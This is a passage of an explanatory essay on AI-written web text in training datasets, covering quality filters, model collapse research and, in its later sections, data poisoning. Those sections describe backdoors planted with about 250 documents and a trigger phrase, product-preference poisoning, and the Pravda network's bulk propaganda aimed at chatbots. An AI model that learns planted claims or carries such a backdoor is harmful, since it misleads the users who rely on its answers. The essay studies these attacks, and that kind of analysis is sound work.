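A filter can remove most AI-written pages and still leave a dataset with a higher share of them. Suppose a quarter of the pages in an archive are AI-written, and a filter removes 55% of them and 70% of the other pages. Out of 2,000 pages, it keeps 225 of the 500 AI-written ones and 450 of the 1,500 others, so the AI-written share rises from a quarter to a third.

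In general, a filter multiplies the odds that a page is AI-written by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after = odds before × (share of AI-written pages kept / share of other pages kept)

Here the filter raises the ratio of AI-written pages to other pages from 1:3 to 1:2. A second filter with the same bias would raise it to 3:4, making 43% of the pages AI-written. If the first filter had instead kept 20% of the AI-written pages and 30% of the others, the AI-written share would have fallen from 25% to 18%.

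Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows these rates for the filters they use, which could either favour AI-written pages or work against them. Such pages tend to be long, tidy and free of spelling mistakes, and each one is at least slightly different, which could help them pass. But many are commercial, and classifiers that look for educational text may reject them for that reason.

A filter based only on page length can greatly increase the AI-written share of a dataset. Based on the earlier figures from Visokay and colleagues, removing short English pages could raise that share from about 19% to 33%.

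### Votes and links as signs of quality

Developers can rely on other people's choices instead of judging pages themselves. The best-known example is WebText, a dataset OpenAI built in 2019 for its language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, which it took as a sign that a few people had found the page worth reading.

This kept out most pages that nobody cared about, but the threshold was low. A new Reddit post starts with a score of one, so the hose page's owner could have voted it in with two extra accounts, if nobody voted against it and Reddit didn't notice. In 2019 few people had any reason to do this to influence a language model, but people did have reasons to promote pages on Reddit to attract visitors, and a successful promotion would also have put the page into the dataset.

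Reddit votes still influence training data through the "Explain Like I'm Five" examples, but much less directly than in WebText, where votes for a link could admit a particular page. In the newer classifiers, votes only help define what good writing looks like, and one manipulated post among many thousands would barely change that definition. The Reddit examples for Olmo 3 come from a collection published in 2019, so recent astroturfing can't have affected them.

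Developers can also judge a document's quality by how many copies of it exist. According to *Olmo 3*, earlier research found that documents with more duplicates tend to be slightly better, presumably because people copy what they value. A developer who relied on this would reward spammers for publishing the same page many times. The Allen Institute discarded this signal when it removed duplicates, and later used its own quality scores to decide which documents to repeat.

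Links between sites are harder to fake than a few votes, and preferring well-linked domains would reduce the share of AI text. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six groups by PageRank. The two least-connected groups contain 99% of domains and about 70% of the longer pages. In the other four groups combined, the AI-written share rose from around 2% at the end of 2021 to roughly 18% in August 2026. A developer who used only those four groups would therefore have started with less AI text than one who used all longer pages, where the share was 24%.

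Too much useful text would be lost for such a modest reduction. Besides content farms, the two discarded groups include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Zurich city council. People who know a lot about an obscure subject often write for sites that few others link to. Favoring well-linked sites would also help spammers who buy expired domains, because the old links still point to those domains.

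### How much AI text is in finished datasets?

Nearly all published measurements cover the web or Common Crawl, and researchers lack good counts for finished training datasets. Leading laboratories disclose little about their filters or the text they keep, so outsiders can't produce these counts. Some laboratories use methods like those in the open datasets. For example, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Meta's Llama 3 among the models that relied on quality classifiers. But a company with more money could use larger classifiers, check facts, or buy better text, and outsiders couldn't learn this by studying the open pipelines.

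AI probably wrote well under 11% of the web text that the Allen Institute started with for Olmo 3, though this is a rough estimate and the institute's filters may have changed the share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of longer pages were AI-written in August 2026, after the share had grown by 8.1 points a year for 19 months. This implies about 11% in January 2025, just after the last of the 104 Common Crawl archives that the institute used. At least 68 of those archives must predate ChatGPT, because Common Crawl published only 36 between ChatGPT's release and August 2026. A dataset built from this year's archives alone would start with a far higher share of AI-written text.

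Developers could test their own data before training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a method that scores a whole collection of documents instead of judging each one. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. All three measures tend to change when a collection contains AI text. The program compares them with text from before language models were common and computes a distance:

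*s* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

Here *f* is the list of three measurements, *μ* is their average in the older text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. With only one measurement, *s* would be the number of standard deviations between the collection and the average.

A simple alarm threshold raised false alarms four times as often as intended, and getting close to the target required a more careful method. Legal documents and computer code are naturally repetitive, so they need their own thresholds. Myakala and colleagues tested small English collections that they had contaminated themselves, mostly with text from small models. Their results therefore show that the method can rank such collections by how much AI text they contain, but don't show how much is in any real training dataset.

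Machine-written text has been a problem for longer in languages with little text online. Earlier research cited by He and Govindan found that machine translation accounts for much of the web in such languages. For example, suppose a content farm automatically translates 20,000 English articles into a language with 10,000 web pages of its own. The translations would make up two thirds of all pages in that language, while the originals would make up 0.2% of an English web with 10 million pages.

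The developer of an English model can use a language check to discard machine translations into smaller languages. A developer who wants a model to speak one of those languages has to separate the translations from the original writing, and may have little text left afterwards. Using only archives from before ChatGPT wouldn't solve the problem, because website owners were already using translation programs.

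### Blocked sites, licences and recycled pages

The supply of good text is also changing because some reputable publishers now block AI crawlers. The Allen Institute's crawler, which collected the academic PDFs, follows robots.txt and does not bypass paywalls. If careful publishers block crawlers more often than content farms do, a new archive will contain a larger share of poor pages even if the number of such pages on the web stays the same.

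Losing careful publishers need not raise the AI-written share of pages by much. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages are AI-written and another 20 come from careful publishers. If half of the publishers' pages disappear, the AI-written share rises from 24% to about 27%, or to 30% if all of them do. Losing the content of those pages may matter more. Older archives may still hold a publisher's earlier work, but they won't have its tests of new products.

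Companies can regain access to some of this text by paying for a licence. OpenAI has deals with News Corp and Reddit, and Google has one with Reddit. Such deals favour developers who can pay and publishers large enough to negotiate, so they do little for open datasets or for small sites with honest reviews. A licence also doesn't guarantee quality. Reddit's posts include covert marketing that its moderators have missed, and a buyer receives it along with the genuine posts.

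Another response to the shortage is to rewrite pages that the filters would reject. Yu and Xiong trained a small language model to rewrite web text so that it scores higher for quality while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length. They rewrote their whole 72-billion-token sample and kept the 7.2 billion tokens that the DataComp-LM classifier scored highest. They combined these with the 7.2 billion tokens of original text that had passed the same classifier, so half of the final dataset was deliberately AI-rewritten.

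This experiment used small models, but some large public datasets also include rewritten text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention Nemotron-CC, whose developers took low-quality text that had already been filtered and rewrote it in the style of Wikipedia to improve it.

In a sample of 30,000 documents, the versions rewritten with Yu and Xiong's method supported 95% of the key points in the originals. Developers want that fidelity when a page is accurate but badly written. But a faithful rewrite of the hose page will still name Verdano as the best hose, and its improved prose makes it more likely to pass the filter.

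## Does training on AI-written web text make models worse?

A language model trained on the hose page may later write new hose pages, which crawlers may collect for the next model. If this keeps happening, each generation of models learns partly from the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe how this loop can damage models, which they call model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output looks little like the original data and often varies much less.

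The main cause is that every training set is a limited sample. Suppose one in 1,000 articles about hoses explains how to mend a brass coupling. If a model learns from 1,000 random articles, the chance that none covers this repair is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A model that only reproduced its training data would then never explain the repair, and neither would any later model trained only on its output. Shumailov and colleagues name two other causes. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and its training procedure may introduce errors.

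To test this on language, the researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated the process.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance worsened only slightly. The model's perplexity was 115 before any training on these articles, so even the later generations had learned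 a good deal.

Some of the output was much worse than average. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated text with beam search, which may have made matters worse because it looks for the most likely continuation and so favours common phrasing. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

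### A bell curve that learns from itself

The mechanism is easier to follow in a model with only two numbers, an average and a standard deviation. Suppose the lifetimes of garden hoses follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two years, which makes the variance four. The first model is a bell curve fitted to the lifetimes of 100 real hoses. Each later model is a bell curve fitted to 100 lifetimes drawn at random from the previous model.

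The usual way to fit such a curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is a little too small on average. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the factor for *n* samples:

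expected variance = true variance × (*n* − 1)/*n*

With 100 samples, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. In the hose example, the variance falls from 4 to about 1.5, and the standard deviation from 2 years to about 1.2. About one real hose in 44 lasts more than 14 years, but only about one in 2,000 would on a curve with the same average and the smaller variance.

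Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias, but the curve still collapses. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the corrected variance estimate goes to zero with probability 1. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random number that averages 1, but a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves only 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average across runs from falling.

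How fast the variance shrinks depends on the sample size. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance under maximum likelihood would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value.

### Keeping the old text

In this example, each generation's training data replaces all the earlier data. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay in the archives when new ones arrive. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of replacing the old data and adding to it.

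Their mathematical model fits a linear formula with *d* inputs to *T* noisy examples. The fitted formula then produces *T* new examples, with fresh noise of variance *σ*², for the next generation. If new data replace the old, the error of generation *n* on real data is

*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

If the data accumulate, it is

*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The first part of both formulas is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. By the tenth generation, this error is multiplied by 10 under replacement and by about 1.55 under accumulation. The multiplier under accumulation never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

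The squares appear because the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data by generation *i*, so its noise shifts the fitted formula by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. A larger dataset without the original examples would not keep the error bounded. If generation *i* gets *i* times as many examples, all of them from the previous model, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is about 2.9 after ten generations and grows slowly without limit.

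Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new set of the same size. Every kind of model got worse over time when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment shows what happens when models copy a fixed source, whether people or AI wrote it.

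In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly despite accumulation, and the later models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. In the linear model, accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the first generation is still the best one. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) likewise concludes that accumulation alone cannot make models better, because it adds no new information about the real world.

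### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether the models trained on accumulating data "collapsed" depends on the definition. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 earlier papers and found eight definitions in use. Three require error on real data to rise, whether catastrophically, by any amount, or without limit. Four concern the model's output: variety shrinks to almost nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things with no basis in the real data. The eighth is that extra training data improve a model less than they used to.

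In the linear model with accumulating data, error rises by up to 64%. This counts as model collapse if the term means any increase in error, but not if it means error that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams that disagreed in this way about the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off.

They also find several meanings of "model collapse" in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. In the bell-curve theorem, the distance from the real data grows without limit because the average drifts a little with each new sample and nothing corrects it. Rare cases also vanish in that model, but they are not why the distance grows.

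Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst outcomes come from studies in which developers delete all their data after each model and train the next one only on its predecessor's output. Real developers keep their old data, add new human text and improve their filters. Total collapse would also take a very long time. If each model simply copies the frequencies in its sample, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of variety. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

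This calculation is of little use for judging the first losses, which can come in a single generation, as with the brass couplings. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they do expect models to lose rare data, though they say it is unclear how much or how fast. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the papers are not fully independent.

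### Can 1% be too much?

The strongest opposing result is that even a small share of AI-written data can set a limit on how good a model gets. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a linear model that learns from a mixture of real and synthetic examples, and found that 1% of synthetic data can be enough. When examples greatly outnumber inputs, the error in a simple case is about

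*σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how much the synthetic examples differ from the real ones. The first term shrinks as the developer adds data, but the second doesn't if the synthetic share stays the same.

With 100 inputs and *σ*² and *c*² both equal to 1, the second term is 0.0001 if 1% of the examples are synthetic. The first term stays larger until the developer has a million examples, so the developer would not notice the limit for a long time. If 24% are synthetic, the second term is about 0.058 and exceeds the first after about 1,700 examples.

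The result depends on what counts as synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues include any training data whose distribution differs from the test data's. If the test data were expert reviews, a three-dollar article about hoses by someone who had never used one would also count as synthetic. The danger then comes from text that is consistently wrong, and AI-written text matters to the extent that it is wrong in ways human text isn't. If *c*² is close to zero, the limit nearly disappears.

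The researchers also tested small GPT-2 models on children's stories and found that adding synthetic stories slowed improvement. They expected the error to level off eventually, but the experiment did not go far enough to show this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states as a general fact that a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

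### Fresh human text in every batch

Most of the earlier theory leaves out the new pages that people are still writing. Turgeman and Tirer added new real data to the bell-curve model. In their version, each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the latest fitted curve. The developer cannot tell them apart and keeps everything.

They proved that the fitted curve converges on the truth as long as a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. Whether the curve converges depends on the number of new real samples in each round, divided by the total number of samples collected so far. If these fractions add up to infinity, the curve converges on the truth. Otherwise, some error always remains. With equal batches and a constant 10% of real data, the sum is roughly 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit.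 If the real share in round *t* is only 1/*t*, the fractions shrink like 1/*t*², so their sum is finite and some error remains.

However, convergence can be very slow. When less than half of the new data is synthetic, error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, the cost rises steeply:

| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
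|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

For comparison, AI text appears on about a quarter of the longer pages in Common Crawl, and Graphite estimates that it makes up half of new English articles. The turning point at 50% comes from a bell curve, so it doesn't predict what will happen with language models, which are far more complicated. Turgeman and Tirer saw the same pattern when they trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures, although at high synthetic shares the quality eventually stopped improving.

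This result differs from the one from Dohmatob and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the data has a fixed error. In the bell-curve model, the data comes from the latest curve, so it improves as the curve does. The web has some of both kinds of data. Newer models write more accurate text than older ones, but the old pages stay online, and a content farm can use whichever model is cheapest. A thousand pages that praise untested hoses would all be wrong in the same direction, and using a better model to write them wouldn't correct the error.

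Bakshi and Chakraborty studied the case where developers do discard old data, using a simple model that predicts the next token from its frequency in the sample. With large datasets of constant size, the average error settles at

original error / (1 − *p*²)

where *p* is again the synthetic share. A share of 24% raises the error by about 6%, 50% raises it by a third, and 90% makes it more than five times as large. If the datasets keep growing and the real share stays above some minimum, the error instead falls towards zero.

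Dataset growth matters in other analyses too. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that repeated training on datasets of the same size loses information irreversibly, and that datasets must grow faster if the estimation method is biased. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed amounts of real data seem insufficient. In practice, this is compatible with the bell-curve theorem, because a developer with 1% of real data would need an impossible amount of text to benefit from it.

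Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) model the question as a game in *Language Generation with Replay*. An opponent secretly picks a language and shows the learner valid sentences from it, but can also mix in the learner's own earlier sentences, including invalid ones. The learner succeeds if, after some point, all its new sentences are valid. The recycled sentences do no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, but they can make a solvable problem unsolvable if the number needed varies from language to language. The learner's successful strategies resemble data cleaning and watermarking, in which a developer marks a model's output so that programs can recognise it later.

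### When developers choose the synthetic text

Developers already add AI-written text to their training data on purpose, which suggests that it doesn't always make models worse. In the largest test of this practice, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens.

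Their natural text came from unfiltered Common Crawl archives. A 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral produced the synthetic text. It rephrased Common Crawl pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers, and wrote new "textbooks" from keywords and outlines. The researchers measured each trained model's loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated, on 14 other kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

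| Training text | Compared with natural web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds natural | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training text, when the total is large |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third natural | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds natural | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

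The researchers trained about 400 of these models to find the best share of synthetic text. The best share was consistently about 30% for the Wikipedia-like version. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to about 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small experiments and rose in larger ones. Pages rephrased by a model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those rephrased by a model with 3 billion, but using a model with 70 billion brought no further gain and made results worse for the Wikipedia-like pages.

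These results suggest that a small share of synthetic text doesn't always harm a model. When Kang and colleagues extended their curves to 8 trillion tokens, the mixtures with rephrased text still showed no sign of harm. The synthetic textbooks caused some of the damage that theories of model collapse predict, so the type of synthetic text matters.

One likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps much of what its human author knew. A textbook that a model writes from a keyword contains only what the model had already learned, including its mistakes. The web has both types of AI text. A plumber who has a chatbot tidy up a page about frozen pipes contributes their own knowledge, while the owner of the hose page contributes only a search phrase.

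The study covered a single generation, so it can't show whether errors build up over many. It measured only how well models predict text, not their factual accuracy or reasoning. It also started from unfiltered pages, where rephrasing cleans up bad writing that a filter would have removed, so the gain over well-filtered text could be smaller.

A separate project, *BeyondWeb* (2025), suggests that the benefits of synthetic data remain at a somewhat larger scale. It reports that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 23.2 billion tokens of the project's carefully designed synthetic data matched the test results of one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

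In such projects, developers control things that nobody controls on the web. They choose the original pages, the instructions and the model that does the writing, and they can train small models on a sample before using the rest. They can also check the finished text for copied test questions, which could make a model look better than it is. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that even in the worst case, only 0.057% of the generated documents shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test.

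Developers also know exactly how much synthetic text they have added, so they can stop at 30%. With web text, they have to rely on detectors to estimate how much is AI-written. The people who publish that text also have aims other than training models. The owner of the hose page, for example, wanted a high search rank and a commission, and had no reason to care whether a future model learned anything true from it.

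Research on low-quality web text in general doesn't settle the question either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that filtering seems to matter less as developers use more computing power, and that a large enough model could eventually do better on raw Common Crawl than on filtered text. But reaching that point could take up to around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and the text dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI writing.

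### Languages with little text

The reassuring argument about trillions of models assumes an enormous supply of text. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that many communities don't have that much text, so collapse would affect them first. The bell curve example gives this view some support, because the curve shrinks in 100 generations with 100 samples but takes a million generations with a million samples.

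They argue that text in small languages is already rare in a dataset dominated by English, so it is among the first things a model would lose. AI writing could also make up a larger share of the text in these languages, because anyone can generate it cheaply, while human writing online depends on education, time and money. The obvious remedy is to collect more human text, but small communities are the least able to pay for it. They add that filters may mistake unusual but genuine language for bad text and discard it.

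The direct evidence is thin. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to score sentences in several languages that share the Latin alphabet, then generated more text in each language and added it. The scores shifted towards greater predictability, most of all for Swedish and Polish, neither of which is a small language by world standards. The experiment shows only that a model's output is more predictable to that model than human writing is, not that a new model trained on the mixture would get worse at Swedish. The researchers call the result preliminary.

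It is also uncertain whether smaller languages have more AI text. Visokay and colleagues found a lower share of AI text on pages without English than on English-only pages. But the pages without English include large languages such as German and Chinese, and detectors miss more AI text outside English.

Jarvis and colleagues also consider that repeated learning may do some good. Human languages seem to become more regular as each generation learns them from the last. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows mathematically that simple artificial networks can similarly settle on a well-structured set of data instead of degrading. But greater regularity can make a language less expressive, and a small community has less text from which to recover a lost word.

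### Why better models don't settle the question

Language models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, that each new model would be visibly worse than the last. AI-written pages may have done some harm so far, but developers' improvements have outweighed it.

The continued improvement of models does not rule out harm from AI-written text, because developers have also been using more computing power, better filters, carefully made synthetic data and new post-training methods. Suppose AI-written pages make pretraining 10% less efficient in a year when better methods make it twice as efficient. The new model would still be 1.8 times as efficient to train as the old one, and nobody could detect the 10% loss from its test scores alone. Much of the training text also dates from before ChatGPT, so the effect of the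 newest pages may still be small.

A loss of variety would be even harder to notice, because most tests report averages. Suppose one test sentence in 1,000 is about a rare subject, and a new model's loss on those sentences doubles from 4 to 8 while its loss on everything else falls from 2.50 to 2.49. The average still falls, from about 2.502 to 2.496, so the new model looks better although it is far worse on the rare subject. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring error on rare cases separately.

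Many common benchmarks use questions with one correct answer, so a model can score perfectly by giving the same answer in the same words every time. Lost variety would show up on questions with many good answers, for example if 1,000 people asked for advice on a leaking hose and all of them were told to buy a new one. Accuracy can also decline while the prose stays good. Myakala and colleagues cite earlier research in which fluency and factual accuracy diverged as language models trained on their own output.

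A direct test would be to train two models in the same way on the same amount of recent web text, keeping the AI-written pages for one and replacing them with human-written pages on the same subjects for the other. Researchers would then compare the models on rare subjects, small languages and the range of their answers, as well as average loss. None of these studies ran such a test. Kang and colleagues came closest, but they used synthetic text they had generated themselves.

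## Can text planted on the web change what a model learns?

The owner of the hose page wants shoppers to find it, and if a developer later trains a model on it, that is an accident. The maker of the Verdano hose might instead publish a thousand pages so that next year's models recommend the brand from memory. This is data poisoning, which means placing text where developers will collect it for training in order to change how the trained model behaves. The maker could also write the same pages for AI search to retrieve this week. Either way, a shopper may read that Verdano is the best hose, and people often speak of "poisoning" or "grooming" a model without distinguishing these cases.

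The difference matters for the remedy, because dropping a page from search does not undo what a model has already learned.

A researcher can tell learning from retrieval by asking the question with web access switched off. If the model still recommends Verdano, it must have picked up the name in training. If it recommends Verdano only when it can search, the pages are influencing its answer through retrieval. The question shouldn't mention the brand, because a model may go along with the suggestion. The test can't show why somebody published the text, so it can't distinguish poisoning from accident.

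Models with web access don't always use it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend brands in 42 categories with web search available, and it never searched.

### How many documents does it take?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined 10 popular datasets and showed that outsiders could add text or images of their choice to such datasets. This was possible because many datasets drew on pages that could change after the developers had chosen them. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. They supplied software that checks whether downloaded data still match the original.

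They also estimated that an outsider could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a training snapshot. But Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the training text for Olmo 3, so the altered text would make up about 26 of every million tokens.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether so little planted text could change a model's behaviour. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted. They tried to plant four behaviours, including a preference for one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson. Three of the four were still measurable after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The exception was complying with harmful requests.

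0.1% of a dataset as large as Olmo 3's would be 5.9 billion tokens, or nearly six million pages of 1,000 tokens each. That is about 20 times the 290,000 posts on the network of 18 AI-written sites that He and Govindan found. If poisoning needed a fixed share of the data, larger datasets would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a larger model may not take more planted documents than poisoning a smaller one. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each model's training text. The documents taught the model a backdoor, which made it produce gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase.

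The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution.

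Making a model recommend Verdano could take far more than 250 pages. The trigger was a phrase that ordinary text would hardly ever contain, so probably nothing in the clean data conflicted with what the model learned about it. A claim about Verdano would have to compete with thousands of pages that discuss the best garden hose, most of which name other brands.

The behaviour was also harmless and very simple. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. In a smaller experiment, a trigger that switched a model from English to German gave similar results, but the effect slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The researchers did not test whether either backdoor would survive realistic chatbot training. Their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's.

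### The Pravda network

The main real case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 websites and in 47 languages. The network only republishes material from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official websites, recently at about 18,000 articles a day. A French government agency linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025.

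Very few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors to one of the sites. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Low readership is weak evidence of that aim, since the operators may also publish in bulk to impress whoever pays them.

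The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA describes in *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The documents set out plans to influence search engines and chatbots with sites that resemble Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The agency built at least three such sites, but their hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show whether any model learned from the sites.

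In a NewsGuard audit, ten leading chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of their answers to questions about 15 false stories (Sadeghi and Blachez, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The Decoder reports that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no clear response in 18%.

In their reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues criticised the audit for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules. They also said it used obscure questions and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own results, which they attributed to data voids, only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a falsehood. But only one of the others explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about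 a third treated the network's claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

Neither study shows what the models had learned. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations on many kinds of questions, but citations indicate retrieval, and a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Alyukov and colleagues' results are good evidence that Pravda rarely reached answers through search in April 2025, but very weak evidence about training.

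Newer audits also mostly measure retrieval. In July, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported that the British think tank Demos had studied 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos partly blamed false material that chatbots retrieve from credible-looking sites.

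The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a much higher rate. The group asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. About 70% of each model's 128 answers on false or contested claims repeated the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers, and Mistral in 48%. Because the researchers deliberately looked for data voids, the figures are not comparable with Demos's or with the mostly successful corrections in NPR's test.

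One part of the GDI study comes closer to separating the causes by blocking 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Perhaps other sites repeated the same claims. The sample is too small to tell, and Claude could still search the rest of the web, so the result isn't evidence that it had learned the claims.

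### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of a US think tank, gives the most direct count of the network's pages in potential training data. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. If each article has 500 tokens, they total 20 million tokens, or about three in every million tokens of a dataset as large as Olmo 3's. Developers' filters might remove many of the articles.

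DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than the count supports. DFRLab cites the finding about 250 documents to support its warning, but those documents all teach the same response to a rare trigger, unlike news articles that repeat Kremlin claims.

To check what a model had learned, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the openings of known articles and let it continue them offline. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of the site's pages.

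The RT result shows that propaganda can pass a large developer's filters and leave a lasting trace in the model. The model might still not repeat the claim as true if someone asked about it, because a model can memorise an article and also learn that it is false. The failure with Doppelgänger is hard to interpret too, since a model memorises only some of its training text.

DFRLab could not properly test for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. Even if a newer model completed a TASS report that Pravda had copied, it might have learned the text from TASS.

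### Propaganda written for people

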